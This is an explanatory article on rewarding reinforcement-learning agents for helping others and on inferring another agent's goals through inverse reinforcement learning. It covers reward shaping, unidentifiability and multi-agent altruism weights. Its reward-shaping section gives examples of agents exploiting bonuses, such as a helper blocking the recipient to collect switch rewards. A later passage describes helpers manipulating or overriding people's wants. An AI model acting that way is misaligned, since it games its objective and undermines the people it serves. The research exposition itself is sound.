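# Why explicit rewards for altruism are hard to scale

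## Rewarding an agent for benefiting others

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Most agents are rewarded for their own success at a task, such as winning a game or walking without falling over. An agent can also learn to help others, most directly by being rewarded whenever they benefit.

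Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, argued that explicitly rewarding an agent for benefiting others is hard to scale because the trainer has to know what the other party wants, and even then has to tune the reward by hand for each new setting. How true this is depends a good deal on how the trainer writes the reward. Below, the helper is the agent in training, and the recipient is the agent it should benefit. An external reward is one that a designer specifies, rather than one that the agent computes from its own observations.

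### Markov games, and a door

The usual mathematical model for a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) defines it with four parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and the agent tries to learn the policy that earns the most total reward.

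Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its full value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 0.36.

With several agents the model becomes a Markov game, or stochastic game in Devlin and Kudenko's older term. All the agents share the same states, but each has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do at once. For n agents the game is the list

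⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ, T, R₁, …, Rₙ, γ⟩

where S is the set of states, Aᵢ the actions of agent i, T the transition function and Rᵢ the reward function of agent i. "The best policy" loses its simple meaning here, because how well a policy does depends on everyone else's. The common substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (one per agent) from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Learning gets harder too: while the other agents are still learning, the same action in the same state can have different consequences from one attempt to the next.

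In one of the games that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, two agents, a helper and a recipient, move about a grid, and each picks one of five actions at every step. An apple lies in row 2, column 6, behind a door in row 2, column 4. The recipient can pass the door only if the helper stands on a switch in row 1, column 8. The recipient earns +1 for reaching the apple. The researchers trained the recipient first and froze its policy before training the helper.

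Without a reward, every action has the same value to the helper, so it has no reason to go near the switch. The designer has to work out what to reward.

### Three ways to write the reward

The simplest answer is to copy the recipient's reward:

R_helper = R_recipient

In the door game, both agents then receive +1 when the recipient gets the apple. The helper is not told about switches, so it has to discover that it receives +1 only in attempts where it happened to be standing in the right cell.

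A copied reward leaves the helper with no goals of its own. Where it has some, the designer can add the others' rewards to the helper's with a weight:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λ × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Here rᵢ is what agent i earns for itself and λ is the altruism weight. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents of this kind in games where cooperation yields the highest reward, but only if the partner also cooperates. Giving even one agent such preferences let learning reach cooperation from a wider range of starting points. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) writes the two-agent case more generally as αR_A + βR_B. A selfish agent A has α = 1 and β = 0, a "prosocial" one has α = β = 1, and the copied reward has α = 0 and β = 1.

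The same weight on others' rewards can mean different things in different papers, because researchers normalise it differently. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide λ by the number of other agents, n − 1. On their scale, an agent at 0 ignores the others, an agent at 1 values its own reward and the others' average reward equally, and an agent at −1 values the others' average loss as much as its own gain. Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the others' rewards without dividing and searched for a good weight between 0 and 2. In a game with five agents, a weight of 1 in their formula equals a weight of 4 in Villin and Dimitrakakis's.

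Suppose the grid in the door game also holds a coin worth 0.6 to the helper, too far from the switch for the helper to reach both. Without discounting, the helper goes to the switch only if λ is above 0.6. If the coin is worth 1.2 instead, even a helper that weighs the recipient's reward equally with its own will collect the coin, although the recipient's need hasn't changed.

Adding rewards up also determines who gets them, which the designer may not have intended. Jaques and colleagues found that agents given the summed reward earned more in total in both test games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, though, the group seemed to settle on a solution in which some agents received no reward.

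The remaining option is to reward the helper for specific helpful events, say +0.1 for every step it spends on the switch. This is common practice in robotics. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents five simulated care tasks in which a robot arm assists a humanoid with impaired movement, with a separate set of rewards written for each. In the scratching task, the robot is rewarded for approaching the itch and then, once close, for pressing with about 3 newtons while moving at about 0.1 metres per second. In toothbrushing, the target force is 1 newton, and the robot is rewarded for applying it only within 5 centimetres of the mouth. Each reward has its own multiplier, from 0.1 for turning the hook correctly to 10 for bringing a weak arm to the waist. An optional extra reward represents the person's preferences for how the task is done, and the designers set it at 40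 to 50 per cent of the robot's maximum reward per step.

Rewards for different events also interact. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the 21 weighted outcomes that OpenAI used to train its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. A win adds 5 to the reward, a unit of gold adds 0.006, and killing an enemy hero subtracts 0.6. The designers gave kills a negative weight to offset part of the large reward the system already gets from the gold and experience a kill brings.

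To write any of these rewards, the designer has to know certain things beforehand:

- For a copied reward, the designer needs the recipient's reward function, or a live feed of its rewards during training. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a comparison helper under supervision, and it needed direct access to the recipient's rewards.
- A weighted reward calls for the same access to every agent whose welfare counts. Jaques and colleagues state this as a requirement, and Villin and Dimitrakakis assume it, which they consider reasonable among individuals who know each other. All the rewards must be in comparable units, and somebody has to choose λ. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, observe that designers usually choose the size of such social terms by hand.
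- An event reward needs no access to the recipient's rewards. The designer must instead know which events help this recipient in this environment, how to detect them, and what each is worth against the rest. That amounts to having worked out both the goal and the route to it in advance.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is an old technique that adds intermediate rewards so that an agent learns faster than it would from the final outcome alone. The speedup can be large. In a small-scale OpenAI experiment, Dota 2 agents rewarded only for winning or losing still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, but they needed far more play than agents with shaped rewards.

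The agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards and neglect the outcome. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair nets +1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps repeating the pair eventually collects more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

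The door game has the same weakness. Suppose that the helper receives the copied reward plus 0.1 for each step on the switch, that γ is 0.95, and that the game ends when the recipient reaches the apple. If the helper lets the recipient through after eight steps, its discounted return is about 1.3. Standing on the switch for ever would give it 2. The bonus therefore makes it better for the helper to obstruct the recipient, by stepping off the switch whenever the recipient comes near the door and stepping back on afterwards. Even if the helper spends one step in five off the switch, its return is about 1.6.

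Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gains reward for moving to a better state and loses reward for moving back. In Klassen's example, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so the two steps together total −2, the same as without the bonus. In the general proof, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and the two terms cancel after discounting. Only the potentials of the starting and final states remain. For games that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal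 state. Every policy then receives the same correction from a given starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

If the designer of the door game sets Φ = 1 while the helper is on the switch and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95, the helper gets a reward of 0.95 for stepping on, −0.05 for each further time step there, and −1 for stepping off. Discounted back to the start, the rewards for a visit of any length sum to exactly zero, so the helper no longer gains anything by holding up the recipient.

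In games with several agents, the guarantee is somewhat weaker. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a Markov game, but their experiments showed that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows conversely that any bonus of another form may change the equilibria of some game.

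A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can neither spoil a good reward nor turn a selfish agent into a helpful one. The term that makes a helper altruistic has to change the best policy. The theorem covers only the hints a designer adds to the reward, so it does not prevent mistakes in that term. OpenAI's designers modelled their event rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledged that the guarantees did not apply to them. Good hints also require knowledge of the problem, because the ideal potential of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there under the best policy, which is more or less the solution.

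### The claim about scaling

In the abstract of their paper, first posted on 20 July 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues name two obstacles to rewarding agents for altruism. Explicit knowledge of other agents' goals is often hard to acquire, and even with that knowledge, training would require "manually-tuned external rewards for each new environment". They add in the introduction that supervised approaches of this kind do not "scale up easily". They proposed instead to drop external rewards and train the helper to leave the recipient with more choices.

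The abstract changed before the paper appeared at ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference. The published version drops the sentence about manual tuning, so its argument relies only on the problem of people's goals. It adds that these goals may be hard to express fully, and may be ambiguous or even contradictory. This strengthens the first obstacle, because a goal that a person cannot state consistently is a bigger problem than one the trainer has not been told.

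"Scale" here refers to how much more the designer must know and tune by hand for each additional recipient, goal and environment, rather than to network size or computing power.

The three rewards differ considerably on that measure. If the apple moves to the recipient's side of the door, a copied reward adjusts automatically as long as the feed is live, whereas an event reward still reinforces standing on a switch that no longer matters. If a river and a drawbridge replace the door, someone has to rewrite the event reward, but the copied reward can stay as it is. Copying becomes a problem with more recipients, because two of them may want incompatible things and the designer must again choose weights. Adding up many agents' rewards can also slow learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that when an agent has only a weak influence on others' rewards, those rewards are mostly noise to it.

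So the 2021 claim about manual tuning looks right for event rewards and plausible for weights. It is doubtful for a reward copied from a single recipient, which in theory has nothing to tune, though the helper must still happen to perform the helpful act often enough to learn from it. Copying also requires the recipient's reward. In a simulator, the designer wrote that function and can reuse it. A person has no such function to look up, so the usual proposal is to infer one from the person's behavior, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning.

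## Inferring what another agent wants from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive for training a helper because nobody has to write down what the recipient wants. But the designer still has to supply a model of how the recipient turns its wants into actions, and most of the difficulties come from that model.

### From demonstrations to a reward

The input is a set of demonstrations, recordings of the action the recipient took in each state. The observer usually also knows, or estimates, the transition function and the recipient's discount factor. It also needs a behavioural model, a rule that gives the recipient's behaviour under any candidate reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common models. Under optimality, the recipient always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes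 better actions more often. Under maximal causal entropy, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality, it trades reward against keeping its behaviour random.

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a), the action value, is the total discounted reward that the recipient can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the recipient picks good actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. With only two actions, the probability of the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their values.

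Suppose a recipient stands between an apple on the right and a pear on the left, and the observer assumes it wants one or the other. A step to the right is worth 1 more to the recipient than a step to the left if it wants the apple, and 1 less if it wants the pear. With β = 2, the recipient steps right with probability 0.88 if it wants the apple and 0.12 if it wants the pear. The observer sees it step right twice, then left. The probability of that sequence is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.09, if the recipient wants the apple, and about 0.013 if it wants the pear. If the observer initially considered both equally likely, the observer should now be 88 per cent confident that the recipient wants the apple.

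These products are called likelihoods. An algorithm can return the reward function with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian algorithm instead combines the likelihoods with prior probabilities and returns a posterior probability for every candidate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that practitioners tend to prefer a single best estimate because it scales better to complicated environments.

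### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A real observer faces infinitely many candidate rewards, many of which fit the behaviour equally well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this when they set out the problem in 2000. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts, a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so a reward of zero in every state fits any demonstrations. The Boltzmann model avoids this particular problem, because a recipient with zero reward would act at random, so a steady walk towards the apple makes zero reward very unlikely.

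It has its own ambiguity, though, because β and the gap appear in the formula above only as a product. A gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the better action a probability of 0.88, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 1. The observer therefore can't tell a mild desire that the recipient acts on reliably from a strong one that it acts on erratically. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that wrongly guessing the demonstrator's randomness amounts to rescaling the reward.

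The scale of the inferred rewards doesn't matter to a helper devoted to one recipient, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It does matter when the helper has to weigh the recipient's rewards against others, such as its own. Suppose a helper with an altruism weight of 1 must choose between keeping a coin worth 1.5 to itself and getting the recipient an apple. The same recordings of the recipient's behaviour are consistent with the apple being worth 1 or 2 to the recipient, but the helper will keep the coin if it has inferred 1 and give it up if it has inferred 2.

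We also can't tell from behaviour whether the recipient's reward includes a potential-based shaping bonus, because such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies exactly which changes to the reward leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour the same. These are potential-based shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same.

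Both changes preserve the ranking of all policies, so the inferred reward is as good as the true one in the environment where the observer watched the recipient, but it may not be elsewhere. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard behavioural models guarantees that the inferred reward gives the right optimal policies after the transition function or the discount factor changes, even when the model is correct. A helper can easily run into this problem. For example, if a door that used to stay shut now opens, the transition function has changed from the recipient's side.

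More varied data reduces the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when agents' behaviour is suitably noisy, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when the environment contains variables the agents' actions cannot influence, no number of experts is enough to recover the reward fully, although an incomplete reward may still be good enough to train an agent for a different environment.

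### Goals and mistakes

So far the observer has known how the recipient makes decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied an observer that has to learn this too. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They give the observer the person's complete policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

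Without further restrictions, every reward function R is compatible with an agent's observed policy π, because some planner outputs π whatever R is. So whatever a helper does, under some reward function it can't rule out, it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst policy could.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, choosing the simplest pair of planner p and reward R that fits the person's behaviour, doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R yields the person's policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π, and a helper that adopted it would conclude that nothing matters to the person. Another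 combines a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, so everything the person does counts as ideal, including walking into a shut door.

The most troubling pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it comes from reversing both parts of a sensible pair. A person who rationally pursues R is predicted to behave exactly like one who wants the opposite, −R, and reliably does the opposite of what would serve that goal, because the two reversals cancel. The program that describes the reversed pair is only slightly longer.

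In the door game, the sensible pair is a recipient that values the apple at +1 and heads for it. The reversed pair is a recipient that values the apple at −1 and always picks the worst action for itself, so it heads for the apple too. A helper stands on the switch if it believes the sensible pair, but stays off it for the recipient's own good if it believes the reversed pair. Longer observation doesn't settle which is right because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions never changes. If the helper starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a million steps. This doesn't matter for predicting the recipient's next move, but the helper has to act on one reward or the other.

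The claim about the reversed pair is the more secure part of this argument, because it assumes only a programming language in which negating two things takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to quantify many such effects. The result also depends on the choice of language, since one could define a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Such a language seems contrived, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

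### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the observer start with normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or what counts as a mistake that it cannot get from the data. People seem to make such assumptions constantly. They judge each other's goals and errors and often agree, which the theorem implies they could not do from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone.

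One such assumption, that people mostly act in their own interest, eliminates the reversed pair. Any algorithm that uses the Boltzmann model with a positive β already makes this assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore still be useful, but the theorem shows that the designer has to supply assumptions that no amount of data can replace. Ruling out the reversed pair is easy, but a helper also faces many harder questions, such as whether someone who keeps staying up until three in the morning is making a mistake or likes the quiet.

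Another approach is to learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this with ordinary supervised learning, without fixing a model of behaviour in advance. But somebody must already know the correct reward for each training example. The method also relies on new people making mistakes similar to those in the training set.

Asking people what they want still requires the observer to assume that they describe their goals sincerely and accurately. Speaking is an action, so a planner covers it too, and a person who always did the opposite of what served them would also name the wrong goal. Sincerity is often a fair assumption, but accuracy is more doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values, and a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants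 changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Unreliable testimony is probably still good enough to establish whether a recipient wants the apple or dreads it, but it is less useful for working out how much the apple matters compared with everything else.

A last possibility is to look inside the agent. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. This check works only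 if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

In practice, designers choose a behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. In 2022, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. The optimality model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still yields the correct optimal policies if the real person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. It ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in β, so the ambiguity between desire and reliability is one of the more harmless ones.

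Errors about the discount factor are much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. At about 0.5, the two are more or less unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition function, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

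The explanation of the discounting result uses an environment with a short route and a detour. In an illustrative version, the short route earns a person 1 and the detour nothing, and the person's discount factor is 0.94, but the observer believes it is 0.95. Under the observer's assumption, one reward function that fits the person's behaviour perfectly gives 1 for the short route, +190 for the first leg of the detour and −200 for the second. At a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 190 − 0.95 × 200 = 0, which matches its true value. At the person's real discount factor, it is worth 190 − 188 = 2, more than the short route's 1, so a helper that used this reward function would send the person on the detour.

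The example for the transition function is a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to end up straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first favours moving right and the second penalises it. An observer who is wrong about how slippery the grid is could infer either reward function.

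These are worst-case results, as the example with +190 and −200 illustrates. Few designers would take such a reward function seriously. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't excluded.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also found that tiny errors in the human model can lead to huge errors in the reward, but the example they constructed changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They then assumed, roughly, that if increasing some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, increasing that part further doesn't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

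The researchers tested this in three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Their simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, overestimated their control over random events, or were still learning the task. In each case, when the model of the demonstrator was only slightly wrong, so was the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

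However, the unknown reward in these experiments was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The observer already knew that the person was trying to land on a pad and only had to work out where it was. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they suggest that inference is robust when the designer has already narrowed the goal down to a few possibilities. Narrowing it requires knowledge about the recipient and the environment, which someone may have to provide again for each new setting.

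Other work suggests that ordinary human biases are enough to make the inferred reward wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an observer given the correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than switching between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a second one is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann observer infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The method gives no warning of this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong behavioural model the inferred reward is still well defined, but may not be the agent's actual one.

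Research from 2026 supports both sides. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers experts who deviate from the assumed model but whose behaviour a nearby reward function would explain. If the expert differs only in being more or less random than the observer assumes, the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches cause little loss. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which deals with people's ratings of language-model answers, argues that a single rationality parameter β is the wrong model because people's reliability depends on the context and on the particular answer they are rating.

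An error in β is harmless only if it is constant across choices. Suppose someone chooses between two fruits that differ in value by 1, with β = 2, and between two medical treatments that differ in value by 2, with β = 0.5 because the treatments confuse them. They pick the better fruit 88 per cent of the time and the better treatment 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 2 for both choices will infer that the choice of fruit matters twice as much to them as the choice of treatment, when it matters half as much.

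### Recipients that cannot succeed alone

All of these methods need demonstrations, which a recipient that needs help may be unable to provide. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave this as a reason for not comparing their method with inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that even someone with perfect knowledge of the environment could not generate expert demonstrations for the recipient, because the recipient's expert behaviour depends on the helper's policy, which training is supposed to find. In the door game, for example, the recipient can't demonstrate how to get the apple until another agent stands on the switch.

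In their foraging game, two agents collect an apple by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The recipient achieved 94.3 per cent of the normalised reward with a cooperative partner but 4.0 per cent with one that moved at random. An observer watching it with the random partner would have seen very few successes to learn from.

But the circularity is a matter of degree. In the door game, the researchers trained the recipient alongside a helper that acted at random and so sometimes opened the door by accident. The recipient still learned to go for the apple, and an observer could have inferred that goal from the times the door happened to open. Failed attempts are informative too, since someone who keeps trying a locked door probably wants to get through it. An observer could also learn from recipients who already have a competent helper, if such pairs exist, but it would then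 have to separate the two agents' goals.

To learn from failure, the observer has to know what the recipient was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about this. If a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one, a robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. This error is especially likely with recipients who need help, because they have fewer options than an onlooker might think. If the observer wrongly believes that the door was open, it will take the recipient's failure to fetch the apple as evidence that the recipient doesn't want it.

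A recipient may also need help because it is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches a learner improve. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as the learner by treating the learner's latest action as the best one. It can't reliably recover the reward function, because for any inference method there is a learner for which the method never stops making errors. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the observer can recover the rewards from how often it chooses each action. Knowing the best action may be enough for a helper if the task stays the same, but not if the helper's job is to open up possibilities that the learner has never tried.

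### Unstated, contradictory and changing goals

Inverse reinforcement learning works best for goals that people have but don't state. The true goal still has to be among the candidates the observer considers. If the only candidates are the apple and the pear, and the recipient wants to sit in the shade of the apple tree, more data will make the observer increasingly confident that the recipient wants the apple.

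Contradictory goals are harder to infer, because a reward function can't represent them. For example, a person might usually prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, choosing the favourite from each pair with probability 0.88. No assignment of values to the three fruits reproduces these choices. The best-fitting Boltzmann model gives all three the same value, so a helper would take someone with three strong preferences to be indifferent and would have no reason to fetch any fruit.

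Goals also change, whereas the standard methods assume that one fixed reward function explains all the demonstrations. A designer can partly address this by adding the time of day or the person's history to the state, so that one reward function can represent wanting coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. But each addition divides the same demonstrations among more states, leaving less evidence about each.

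The most difficult changes are those the helper causes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements, then infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. A pair (p, R) can correctly describe such a person as having the same wants as before but no longer acting in line with them. But the purchases also fit a person who rationally pursues a new want, and a helper that gives this reading even a small probability may gain by creating wants that are easy to satisfy. Even a helper that has inferred the right reward, if it simply maximises that reward, has a reason to take over an imperfectly rational person's decisions, because it could achieve more of the reward than the person would. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

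## Telling an agent's own goals from its concern for others

The methods described so far treat everything the recipient does as a pursuit of its own reward. But people and agents that work together often act out of concern or resentment toward one another. An observer who ignores this can mistake an action meant to help or harm someone else for one that serves the agent's own goals.

Suppose Ana stands on the switch in the door game while Ben fetches the apple, which is worth 1 to him. She chooses the switch over walking away 88 per cent of the time. With β = 2, this means that standing there is worth 1 more to her than leaving. She may like the spot and not care about Ben's reward, or she may care nothing for the spot but value Ben's reward as much as her own. She may even count Ben's gain as her loss, but value the spot at 2 and so stay anyway. All three explanations fit her behaviour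 equally well.

Motives are ambiguous even in simple social choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, who had no say. Someone who chooses 3 units each over 3 for themselves and 1 for the other player may be generous, or may just dislike being ahead.

### Adding concern for others to the reward

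Villin and Dimitrakakis use the weighted reward introduced earlier, with a separate altruism level λᵢ for each agent. In a group of n agents, agent i has its own reward rᵢ but acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rₖ)

If every agent has λ = −1, the rewards they act on always sum to zero, so the game is purely competitive. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all act on the sum of everyone's rewards, so the game is fully cooperative.

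A helper needs to know rᵢ, the recipient's own goals. If it adopted Rᵢ instead, it would also take on the recipient's grudges. The helper therefore has to estimate λᵢ, the weight the recipient places on others, mainly to remove its effect.

### What one group leaves open

For their theory, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, meaning that each one is Boltzmann-rational given how the others behave. They prove that observing a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous even if the observer already knows every λ.

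As with a single agent, the observer can't rule out a potential-based shaping bonus. But the bonus now takes the form

γ × (average potential of the next state) − (potential of the current state)

and the average depends on what the other agents do. If Ben walks into a door, for example, where he ends up depends on whether Ana is on the switch. The formula uses the partners' behaviour in the demonstrations.

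Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit without assuming any particular form of concern for others. In general, the observer can recover only the reward an agent gets for each action, averaged over what the other agents do. They illustrate the ambiguity with two hunters who each choose between a hare and a stag, which takes both of them to catch. If the two always hunt stag together, the observer learns that each prefers stag when the other hunts stag, but not what either would prefer if the other hunted hare. A game in which two hare hunters each lose 10 fits the observations as well as one in which they both eat.

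### Why this is worse for a helper

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the group stays the same. But a helper usually joins the group or replaces one of its members, so the recipient no longer has the same partners as in the demonstrations.

Suppose a recipient keeps pushing at the door while its partner wanders about and happens to be on the switch 10 per cent of the time. Once past the door, the recipient can only take the apple, which is worth 1 and ends the game. With γ = 0.95, this recipient behaves exactly like one that gets 0.095 for every push at the door and nothing for the apple. The two rewards differ by a shaping bonus whose potential is 1 past the door and 0 everywhere else. The bonus adds an average of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to each push and subtracts 1 from taking the apple. From the door, both recipients can expect a discounted return of about 0.66.

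Now a helper replaces the wandering partner. If the helper infers that the recipient wants the apple, it goes to the switch and stays there. If it infers that the recipient likes pushing at doors, it stays off the switch permanently, because it calculates that an endless series of pushes is worth 0.095 / 0.05 = 1.9 to the recipient, whereas opening the door immediately would allow only one push, worth 0.095. The bonus cancelled out only because the door opened one time in ten, and the helper has changed that probability.

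Skalse and Abate's warning about changed transition functions therefore applies to any helper whose actions have an effect. The false reward in this example has values between 0 and 1, so a designer who excluded extreme rewards would still have allowed it.

### Watching the same agents with different partners

Changing the partner can also resolve the ambiguity if it happens while the observer is still collecting data. If Carl, who doesn't want the apple, replaces Ben, how often Ana chooses the switch will show her motive. She will still choose it 88 per cent of the time if she likes the spot, but only 50 per cent if she chose it only to help Ben. If she resented Ben, she will now choose it 98 per cent of the time, because nothing reduces her enjoyment of the spot.

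This comparison requires the observer to know that Ben wants the apple and Carl doesn't. It has to learn that from their behaviour, which may also reflect their feelings about Ana. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if the observer sees every agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can determine each λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough when there is one more agent than the game has places. For a two-player game, the observer could watch three agents in all three pairings. It needs no more groups when the altruism levels are hidden than when it knows them.

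The researchers define "sufficiently different" by what they call the rank condition. Informally, the agent's actions must have different consequences in the two groups. If both partners ignore the switch, for example, observing the second adds no information. To test the condition, the observer works out how likely each next state is after each action, with the first set of partners and with the second. It arranges these probabilities in a matrix and checks that the matrix contains enough independent equations to rule out every shaping bonus except a constant. In a game with 512 states and five actions, the matrix has 2,560 rows and 1,024 columns, and its rank (the number of independent equations) must be 1,023. Similarly, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) reports that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a single reward function fits the behaviour if and only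 if a rank condition holds.

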